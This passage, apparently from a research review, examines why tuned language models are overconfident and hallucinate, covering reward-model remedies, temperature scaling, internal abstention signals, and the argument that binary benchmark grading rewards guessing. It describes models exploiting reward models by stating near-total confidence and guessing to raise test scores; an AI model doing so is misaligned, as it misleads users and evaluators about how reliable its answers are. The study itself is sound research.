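Plain PPO lowered Llama's ECE because accuracy rose more than confidence, which also rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the sum is about 93% for the SFT model, 94% after plain PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence prompts. It rises from SFT to plain PPO on all six tests.

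With confidence prompts, the model's estimated average stated confidence is at least 98.8% on every test. On GSM8K and object counting, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model always stated the same confidence. A reward model that favours high confidence scores would produce this result once the responses it grades include scores.

### Correcting the reward model

PPO-M, one of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the reward model before PPO. Its training data contains each chosen and rejected reply with both a high and a low confidence score. The loss trains the reward model to score a chosen reply higher when its stated confidence is high, and a rejected reply higher when its stated confidence is low. PPO-M needs no answer key because it uses people's preferences in place of correctness labels.

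PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) from the reply, gets a reward r̂ for the rest, and then computes

r = r̂ + 2·(r̂ − m)·(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of past rewards. Suppose m = 0.5. A reply worth 0.8 earns 1.1 if it states full confidence and 0.5 if it states none. A reply worth 0.2 earns −0.1 with full confidence and 0.5 with none.

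Both remedies gave a lower ECE than plain PPO on all six tests, and the models stayed about as good at conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, plain PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

But the remedies mostly improve the level of confidence, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C reduced ECE from 0.21 in the SFT model to 0.05, while AUROC stayed at about 0.58. Across the six tests, AUROC for the two remedies ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. The PPO-C formula also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so a model that expects an above-average reward does best by stating full confidence, however small the expected advantage.

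A version for DPO did better at separating right from wrong answers. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, further training lowered a Mistral-7B DPO model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. A control model trained on the same replies without the confidence comparisons reached an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.60, so the extra data explains only part of the gain.

### Answers in the assistant's turn

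The chat format can raise confidence without any further change to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than in the user's. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that the models in their set-up could not distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied, but a chat template provides that information.

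The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, confidence averaged 8 to 20 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's part of the conversation, depending on the test and how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2, a closed model, the difference was 8 points for P(True), 11 for stated percentages and 22 for phrases such as "very high". For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, it was only 2 or 3 points for both kinds of stated confidence.

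Only one of the four options in an MMLU question is correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers in the assistant's part, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. In the user's part it was between 135% and 243%, which is closer to 100% but still inconsistent.

The researchers suggest that the models treat having given an answer as evidence for it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers. But one of the prompts for stated percentages referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference.

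The researchers propose using the effect to repair calibration by moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. Subtracting the reported differences from the chat-format averages on MMLU gives an ECE of about 0.19 for P(True), down from 0.29; 0.43 for percentages, down from 0.61; and 0.24 for phrases, down from 0.50. The ECE for phrases is also lower than the base models' 0.34. The repair makes the models less confident overall, but they generally showed no clear separation between confidence in correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't do much to identify their mistakes.

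Studies disagree about how much of the damage comes from the format. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed most of the rise in ECE to post-training and a small part to the template. *The Alignment Paradox* made a similar comparison on trivia questions by counting high-confidence errors:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
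| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper concludes that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. By these counts, that is barely true of Mistral and false of the other two, where most of the additional errors appeared only with the chat template. The counts are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 1,768 such errors, not 924, for tuned Qwen3-8B with its chat template.

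### Undoing the sharpening with a temperature

Reward training may distort a model's uncertainty without destroying it. In the simplest case, the distortion is easy to undo. Suppose the reward equals the log of the starting probability, r(y) = log p(y). The optimum is then proportional to p·exp(log p/β), or p^(1 + 1/β). With β = 0.5, the power is 3, so starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004 after cubing and rescaling.

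Applying a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 3 therefore takes the cube root of each probability and, after rescaling, restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly. The same temperature would restore the model's original probabilities on every question, whatever they were.

A temperature also works fairly well when the reward equals the probability, as in the example with β = 0.1, though no single value is exact. A temperature of about 4.5 brings the first answer in that example from 0.975 back to 0.60. The same temperature would give the top answer 0.86 on a question that started at 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and 0.40 on one that started at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

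Recovering the uncertainty with a temperature requires access to the model's probabilities. On the question that started at 0.9, the tuned model gives its top answer a probability of about 0.99998, so someone who samples 50 answers will almost certainly see only that one. A temperature can't change that answer's 100% share of the sample, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

A temperature also can't recover the original probabilities if the reward favours something unrelated to them. Suppose the reward model scores the second answer 0.3 higher than the others because of its style, and scores the others equally. With β = 0.1, that answer's probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.90, but it is still right 30% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't make the first one the most probable again.

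Kadavath and colleagues found that models Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked miscalibrated at first, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. We would expect this if RLHF had mostly sharpened the original distribution. However, the experiment was a brief part of a study of base models, and Anthropic's training methods may have changed considerably since 2022.

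### Asking a tuned model for a number

For closed models, outsiders often can't get token probabilities, so they have to rely on samples or on stated confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in five assistants. They estimated semantic confidence from ten answers to each question. They also asked each model for one guess, or for four, with a probability for each. The table gives the ECE on 1,000 science questions from SciQ. (Their description of ECE mentions squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those of other studies.)

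| Model | Semantic confidence | Semantic, after temperature | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.149 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error for every model, though only slightly for Claude 2, and much of the error remained. With only ten samples, the answers will often all agree, and temperature scaling can't change the confidence in those cases.

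Asking for four guesses produced much better calibrated confidence. With a single guess, calibration was only slightly better than with sampling for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and worse for both Claude models. Tian and colleagues compare the four-guess result to psychology research showing that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The improvement may also have a simpler cause, since a model that has to divide its probability among four guesses has less left for the first.

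The method didn't work equally well everywhere. On TriviaQA, sampling was already fairly well calibrated, and for Claude 1 the four-guess method was no better than sampling (0.075 against 0.074). On TruthfulQA, the ECE with four guesses was still between 0.20 and 0.37. Letting the models reason step by step before stating their confidence didn't help.

Better calibrated numbers also weren't always more informative. Tian and colleagues dropped the answers with the lowest confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest, averaging over all cut-offs, so a higher score is better. On SciQ, GPT-4 scored 0.820 with sampling-based semantic confidence and 0.815 with four stated guesses. Claude 2 fell from 0.762 to 0.711, and Llama 2 from 0.707 to 0.648. For these models, asking for a number corrected the average level of confidence, but the stated numbers ranked the answers no better than sampling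 did, and sometimes worse.

The results of Tian and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the very high stated confidence that other researchers found in smaller open models. Model size and the request for several guesses may explain the difference. The results of Tian and colleagues don't show that a tuned model can generally report its uncertainty well when asked.

### When sampling stops revealing errors

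The temperature repair depends on a tuned model still spreading its answers more widely on questions it is likely to get wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that tuned models often no longer do this. It measures the spread with semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's sampled answers are divided more evenly among different meanings. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, in tuned models.

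The researchers also sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a high-confidence error. In tuned models, 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning the model repeated the same false name or fact, so resampling can't expose them.

The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, both of which reduce variety. Sampling at temperature 1 or above might have revealed more uncertainty. The experiment shows that a common way of looking for uncertainty can fail, but it doesn't prove that the underlying probabilities had lost that information.

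Five other methods that require no retraining did little better at catching the errors on Llama 3 8B. They included majority voting over ten samples and rejecting answers with high entropy. None removed more than 8.3% of the high-confidence errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors but kept only 65.2% of the correct answers.

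They also looked for the right answer in the model's intermediate layers. For high-confidence errors, the first token of the right answer ranked first in fewer than 5% of cases and below 50th in more than a third. So the tuned models usually weren't suppressing a right answer that had ranked near the top. But a model could still encode uncertainty about its answer without encoding the right one.

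### Signals inside the model

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

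The commit-abstain margin measures a model's preference for answering over abstaining just before it writes its first token. It is the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer, minus the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

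The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and the lowest of the 30 results (one for each combination of model and question set) was 0.64. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models were set to answer them even though their internal states carried information that the questions were unanswerable.

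To find where the preference arises, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward sublayer, the models' two main kinds of component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and close them all in another. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total.

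The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the signal therefore changes behaviour, but mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other.

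Reading the components separately worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the circuit's activity to decide when to abstain. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the sign of the margin, and it reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network trained on an equal number of randomly chosen components did about as well as the margin alone. On two question sets new to the network, the gain over the margin was 6.9 points.

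Semantic entropy was close to chance in this study too, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. It measures variation between answers, and a model can give the same answer every time to an unanswerable question. The trained network's average AUROC was 0.86, which shows that a model can contain a useful signal even when its output is nearly certain.

The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given, while the confident trivia errors are wrong answers to answerable questions. A passage with a missing fact may leave traces in a model's activity that a question about an obscure birthday does not. It is not yet known whether the same circuit would detect ordinary factual errors.

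### What a readable signal shows

The temperature repair shows that the tuned model's probabilities can keep much of the information about which answers are likely to be right. But whoever fits the temperature needs questions with known answers, so the correction comes from outside the model. The temperature repair therefore supports only part of one possible interpretation of these repairs, that a language model has a disposition to track the truth and reward training overrides it.

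What the temperature restores is also the starting model's match to its training text, including any confidence it had in common misconceptions.

The same caution applies to networks that read a model's internal activity. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a network on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Its success shows that the model's internal activity contains information about whether a question is answerable, but the model may not use that information as the network does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a related distinction for stated confidence, which depends both on whether a model has information about its own uncertainty and on whether it expresses that information accurately.

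Changing an internal signal and observing the output is a stronger test of its influence than reading the signal alone. Such tests show that some signals do affect model output. Amplifying the abstention components made models abstain more, and Kumaran and colleagues also increased abstention in Gemma 3 by shifting it toward "low confidence". An influential signal can still be outweighed, as it was on the 27% of unanswerable questions where the margin favoured an answer.

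Showing that post-training overrode the signal would require finding it in a base model, showing that it controlled what that model wrote, and then showing that it had less influence after tuning. Nguyen and colleagues tested only tuned models. Such a signal also doesn't seem to control what base models write, since they usually give a date even for a birthday they haven't learned. Their uncertainty appears as variation between samples. Reward training can remove that variation, but base models mostly don't say when they don't know an answer, so a tuned model would have to learn to do so.

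## The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use discourage models from learning to say that they don't know an answer. They made the argument in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. It has four steps:

1. Under binary grading, which gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, abstaining is never the best response.
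2. Most influential tests use binary grading.
3. Developers train models to do well on these tests, or choose the models that do.
4. Models therefore guess when they are unsure, and hallucinations persist.

The preprint compares language models to students who bluff in written exams. Students also learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is often wiser, but developers judge language models mainly by exam-like tests. The argument has three steps. The first is a small theorem, and anyone can check the second by reading how the tests work. The third, a claim about how companies build models, has the least evidence.

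### Why abstaining never wins

The theorem, Observation 1, concerns a single question. Let R be the finite set of plausible responses, and let A be the responses in R that abstain, such as "I don't know". A binary grader scores each response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every response in A and 1 to at least one response outside A. A probability distribution over possible graders represents the model's uncertainty about which answers are right. Observation 1 states that, for any such distribution, no abstention has the highest expected score.

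The proof starts from the fact that every possible grader gives 1 to some response outside A. The probabilities that each of these responses scores 1 therefore add up to at least 1. Since the number of responses is finite, at least one of these probabilities is above zero. That response's expected score equals its probability of scoring 1, so it is higher than the 0 that an abstention is certain to score.

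Binary grading always gives a model some incentive to guess, but the incentive can be extremely weak. With n possible answers, the best guess has at least a 1/n chance of being right. A model with no idea of the answer gains an average of 0.25 points per question by guessing on a four-option exam, but less than 0.003 points by guessing someone's birthday.

Access to a search engine doesn't change the result, because the model still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing useful. But the theorem fails if the answer key accepts an abstention. Many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are of this kind. One mentions a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that the answer is unknown.

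Binary grading can rank a model that guesses above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 500 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 50%. The other guesses on the rest, is right 10% of the time, and scores 55%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
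| Abstains when unsure | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% | 100% |
| Guesses when unsure | 550 | 450 | 0 | 55% | 55% |

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks the guessing model first, even though its 50 extra correct answers came with 450 errors.

Unlike the first model in this example, real models can't tell exactly which answers they know, so when they abstain more they also lose some correct answers, which lowers their leaderboard scores further. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss in February 2026 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. In their simple check, a model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise. The error rates below follow from the accuracies and a second score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

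| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Errors | Errors with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' errors and one third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every model. Kalai and colleagues chose this check because it is simple, and a better one might withhold fewer correct answers. But any method that sometimes withholds a correct answer and never adds one will lower accuracy.

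### How the main tests grade uncertainty

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine existing tests. The main leaderboard of HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, used five, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, used six. Three tests appear on both. The other two leaderboards belong to single tests: SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). That makes ten different tests. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists how each one treats abstention:

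| Test | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | A language model checks whether the answer is equivalent to the right one | None |
| HLE | Multiple choice or an equivalence check | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
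| SWE-bench | The software patch passes its tests or fails | None |
| WildBench | A language model scores the reply from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, is the only test that gives any credit for abstaining, and even its rubric may favour guessing. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply, which may contain factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with an invented fact. This is an interpretation of the rubric, and Kalai and colleagues don't report how WildBench's grader scores actual abstentions.

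HLE's main score is accuracy, though it also includes a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error can't replace a measure of hallucination, because a model that gives only wrong answers and states 0% confidence in each has a calibration error of zero.

Two of the authors, Kalai and Zhang, selected the tests, according to the statement of contributions in *Nature*. The ten tests, drawn from four leaderboards, are a reasonable but not random sample of what the field was following in 2025. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a "meta-analysis" that found binary grading in eight influential tests, but this should not count as a second review. All eight tests are on the list above, and the citation is probably a mistake, because it credits the analysis to a 2023 publication although HLE, one of the eight, dates from 2025.

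The ten tests also differ in how much they could lead a model to invent facts. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE contain questions that a model may lack the knowledge to answer. On SWE-bench, the equivalent of a guess is a patch that may not work, and submitting one is often sensible because the programmer can test it. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas, where "I don't know" would hardly make sense. Nine of the ten tests use binary grading, but guessing does little harm in several of them.

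Some of these tests matter less in 2026 than they did when Kalai and colleagues reviewed them. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Tests also reward guessing less as models improve. A model that already gets 98% of the questions right can gain at most two percentage points by guessing on the rest.

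Replacing old tests doesn't weaken the second premise if the new ones also score abstention as zero. One sign of change is that, according to the *Nature* article, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But the nine recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contained no calibration figures. The premise was well supported for 2025 and is probably still true, but confirming it would require repeating the review on the tests developers now feature in their announcements.

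### How test scores could change a model

Binary grading could affect a model directly, if developers use it as a training reward, or indirectly, if they use test scores to decide which models and methods to keep.

The argument applies directly to RLVR if the automatic check gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, because the training itself is then a binary test. Suppose a model abstains in half its attempts at a question and guesses in the other half, and 10% of its guesses are right. Its average reward is 0.05. Many training algorithms compare each reply's reward with the average for the same question. Guesses get 0.10 on average, which is above 0.05, and abstentions get 0, so training makes guesses more likely and abstentions less likely.

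This pressure disappears when the guesses are never right, because then every reply scores 0. A model that guesses a birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, so if training samples a few dozen replies, guessing and abstaining will usually score the same. Training rewards guessing on questions that the model sometimes gets right. This would lead to invented birthdays only if the habit spread to questions that the model almost never gets right. RLVR also needs answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding, so the habit might have to spread to other subjects too.

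The results in *The Alignment Paradox* and *Know When You're Wrong* fit this account, but they concern how confident tuned models are in their answers. They don't show that binary rewards made the models abstain less.

In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala says that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. That describes RLVR with a binary reward, but not RLHF in general. A reward model can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer if the people who supplied the preferences recognised the answer as wrong and preferred the abstention. Vempala also calls the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version has since added experiments, but they test how existing models respond to different scoring, not how training affected those models.

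The argument in *Nature* relies more on the indirect route. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise test scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. They state this as common knowledge and cite no study of how developers make these choices.

AI companies publicise their models' benchmark scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and OpenAI has published results on these and several others. SimpleQA counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. Accuracy therefore probably influences developers' decisions, but this evidence doesn't show that any company rejected a more cautious version of a model because it scored lower. Showing that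 would take records of such decisions, or an experiment in which two teams develop the same base model with different scoreboards.

If developers follow the scoreboards, adding one good test of hallucination won't change much. The preprint contrasts hallucination with a trivial fault, the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. A single test can correct that fault because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining does. Suppose a developer averages ten tests, and a cautious model loses 5 points on each of nine, as in the example with 1,000 questions. It would have to gain 45 points on the tenth to break even. The preprint also quotes Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which says that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

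OpenAI's blog post on the work of Kalai and colleagues, "Why language models hallucinate", is more cautious about causes than its title. It says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but measure performance in a way that encourages guessing. Later it says that models will keep learning to guess if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses. Both statements can be true if the scoreboards influence how developers train models and that training teaches models to guess, but this link lacks direct evidence.

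### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

The post's main example compares two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, which the post calls gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues later ran both again for the *Nature* article, without telling the models how their answers would be scored.

| Source of the results | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
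| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's post | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *Nature* | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature* | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both sets of results, but it gives about three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answers, GPT-5-mini gets a little under half right and o4-mini gets less than a quarter right.

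In OpenAI's post, GPT-5-mini abstained on about half of the questions and answered 22% correctly. If it could answer as many questions correctly as o4-mini and had abstained at random, its accuracy would have been about 12%. So it either abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong or could answer considerably more questions correctly than o4-mini.

The comparison also shows roughly how much guessing raises scores on a test like this. In OpenAI's post, o4-mini answered an additional 51% of the questions and got an additional 2% right. If the models had the same knowledge, only about 4% of those extra answers were correct. In the *Nature* results, the figure is about 8%. Guessing raises the score only slightly, much less than on a multiple-choice exam, and produces a very large number of errors.

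These results illustrate the incentive, because ranking the models by accuracy puts the one with far more errors first. They don't show that the incentive made o4-mini guess. The two models belong to different generations, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models that differ only in the scoring used during development. A model could answer nearly every question because its training rewarded correct answers, because the example conversations it was trained on contained few abstentions, or because people preferred answers to abstentions.

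The same results show that a developer can resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above declining to answer, and declining to answer above a wrong answer.

Other developers have also made different choices while facing much the same leaderboards. In the *Nature* experiment, the reported scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the SimpleQA questions without being told to, and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. Of the questions it didn't get right, Claude gave a wrong answer to about half, and Gemini to nearly all. Kalai and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare companies, and they ran every model with default settings. Still, differences this large mean that leaderboard pressure alone doesn't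 determine how often a model guesses.

The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. It also reports that when the model didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. The site says the *Nature* article predicts this outcome. These figures are second-hand, cover only one model, and don't explain why it guesses. If they are right, though, a model can still score highest on accuracy while guessing most of the time when it doesn't know the answer, even on a test that publishes a hallucination rate.

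### Why models start guessing and why they continue

Base models state falsehoods before anyone has graded an answer, for the statistical reasons described in the theorems about pretraining, so grading can't be the original cause of hallucination. The argument about grading is only about why post-training doesn't remove more of these falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues make this distinction too, accepting that several kinds of post-training reduce hallucination but claiming that binary tests make further progress harder.

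That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so the existence of hallucinations in tuned models isn't enough to support it. One would need to show that the same developers, with tests that didn't punish abstention, would have produced models that hallucinate less. There are also several other reasons why hallucinations might persist:

- People who compare replies may prefer confident ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes how a reward model can pick up this preference and pass it on in training. Leng and colleagues found such a bias in existing reward models. It would remain even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.
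- Supervised fine-tuning on new facts can teach a model to make things up. The preprint cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced hallucination at first and later increased it.
- A model's confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. As Yona and colleagues' simulation showed, removing most errors can then cost many correct answers, so a developer might accept some errors whatever the leaderboards reward.

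Even a perfectly calibrated model with the right incentives would still make mistakes. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, up to 10% of its answers will be wrong. Better incentives could remove low-confidence guesses, but not all falsehoods.

Research on the internal workings of models is consistent with the grading argument but doesn't test it. Nguyen and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the idea that training and evaluation reward guessing, but they didn't vary the training or the evaluation. Their ten tuned models leaned toward answering between 11% (Qwen 3.5 9B) and 41% (Gemma 3 4B) of unanswerable questions. Binary tests were standard across the field, so the difference must come from something else, such as the models' size or their developers' training methods.

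The same models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered. Under binary grading, the best policy is never to abstain, so these models did not consistently learn the best policy. Binary grading may still be one influence among several, but this result makes it hard to believe that models simply act like test-takers maximising their scores.

### Deciding to answer and sounding certain

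A hallucination involves both a decision to answer and a confident tone. Observation 1 concerns only the decision to answer. It compares abstentions with all other responses, so "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" counts as an answer. If a grader gives that reply a score of 1 when 1912 is right, hedging does not lower the model's score.

On several of the ten tests, hedging does not lower a model's score. Multiple-choice tests are graded on the letter the model chooses, and SWE-bench is graded on whether the software works. A model could guess on every question, say each time that it was guessing, and get the same score as a model that sounded certain. It would be following the best strategy for a binary test without misleading anyone about how sure it was. So Kalai and colleagues' claim that binary tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty is too broad. Replies that decline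 to answer get no credit, but hedged answers can.

Binary grading also penalizes some other honest replies. Suppose a model is asked for a date and knows only that it was in autumn. The preprint gives "September 30" as a typical bluff and "Sometime in autumn" as the more honest reply. If the grader requires the exact date, the honest reply scores 0, while the bluff might score 1. A model that leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant may also get nothing. In these cases, the grading encourages false precision as well as answering.

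Tests graded by a language model are harder to assess, because an answer's tone may affect its grade. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in maths, so these tests could reward elaborate bluffs. Whether a short hedge lowers the score depends on the instructions each test gives its grader, and finding out would require grading the same answers with and without hedges.

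The confident tone therefore probably comes more from other parts of post-training. Leng and colleagues' experiments with reward models are much more direct evidence on this question than Observation 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They write in the preprint that it deals with the top-level decision about what to say, and in the *Nature* article that adapting existing tests to phrases such as "I would guess" would be desirable. They also point out that exact probabilities can sound absurd in conversation, such as a model's claim to be 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

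### The objection that hallucination is built in

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. Replying to the preprint before the *Nature* article appeared, they argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns in text. It has no contact with the world, so it can't detect when it lacks a fact, and it produces something that fits the pattern instead. They argue that better incentives might change the style of its output but couldn't remove the cause of hallucination.

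Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument depends on two claims about what transformers can't do. The first is that a transformer must always produce a continuation and has no way to withhold an answer. The network does always output more tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know". They accept that a model can learn to abstain as one more pattern of text, but object that it would have no basis for choosing when to abstain.

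The second claim, that a transformer has no internal state that could indicate when to abstain, is empirical, and the evidence is against it. Kadavath and colleagues, using P(IK) estimates, and Kumaran and colleagues, in experiments on Gemma 3, both found usable signals of this kind. In OpenAI's post, GPT-5-mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its accuracy was only 2 points lower, which would be very hard to achieve without some way of telling which answers were doubtful. These signals are imperfect, but they only have to be better than chance for incentives to work.

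Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's factual claims against a structured store of knowledge and forces the model to abstain if a claim doesn't pass. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests, which suggests that an external check can work where a reliable store of facts exists. But adding an oracle doesn't test a change in incentives, so the result doesn't establish that training a model to abstain would fail or that only an external check can work.

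They also overstate the position of Kalai and colleagues, whom they describe as blaming hallucination mainly on evaluation. About half of the preprint explains why pretraining produces errors before any evaluation. Both papers say that a model trained only to match text will fill gaps with plausible inventions, but they disagree about whether later training can stop this.

Kalai and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to Ackermann and Emanuilov, but their existing work does answer the main point. OpenAI's post on their work says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. Vempala says in his talk that post-training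 could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, though he doesn't say how many useful answers would remain.

The objection is strongest for widely repeated falsehoods. Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that a high token probability reflects how well an answer fits patterns in text, and text can be wrong. A reward for abstaining helps only where the model's confidence is low, so it won't correct a misconception that most of the training text repeats.

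## Scoring that makes abstention pay

Exam designers have long discouraged guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues list several large exams that do this or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the US, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess had a one-in-five chance of gaining a point and a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter of a point, so students gained nothing on average by guessing blindly. They still gained on average if they could rule out even one option before guessing.

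Error penalties are also old in machine learning. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between making errors and declining to classify. They propose adding penalties to the tests that developers already care about and telling the model what the penalty is.

### From a penalty to a threshold

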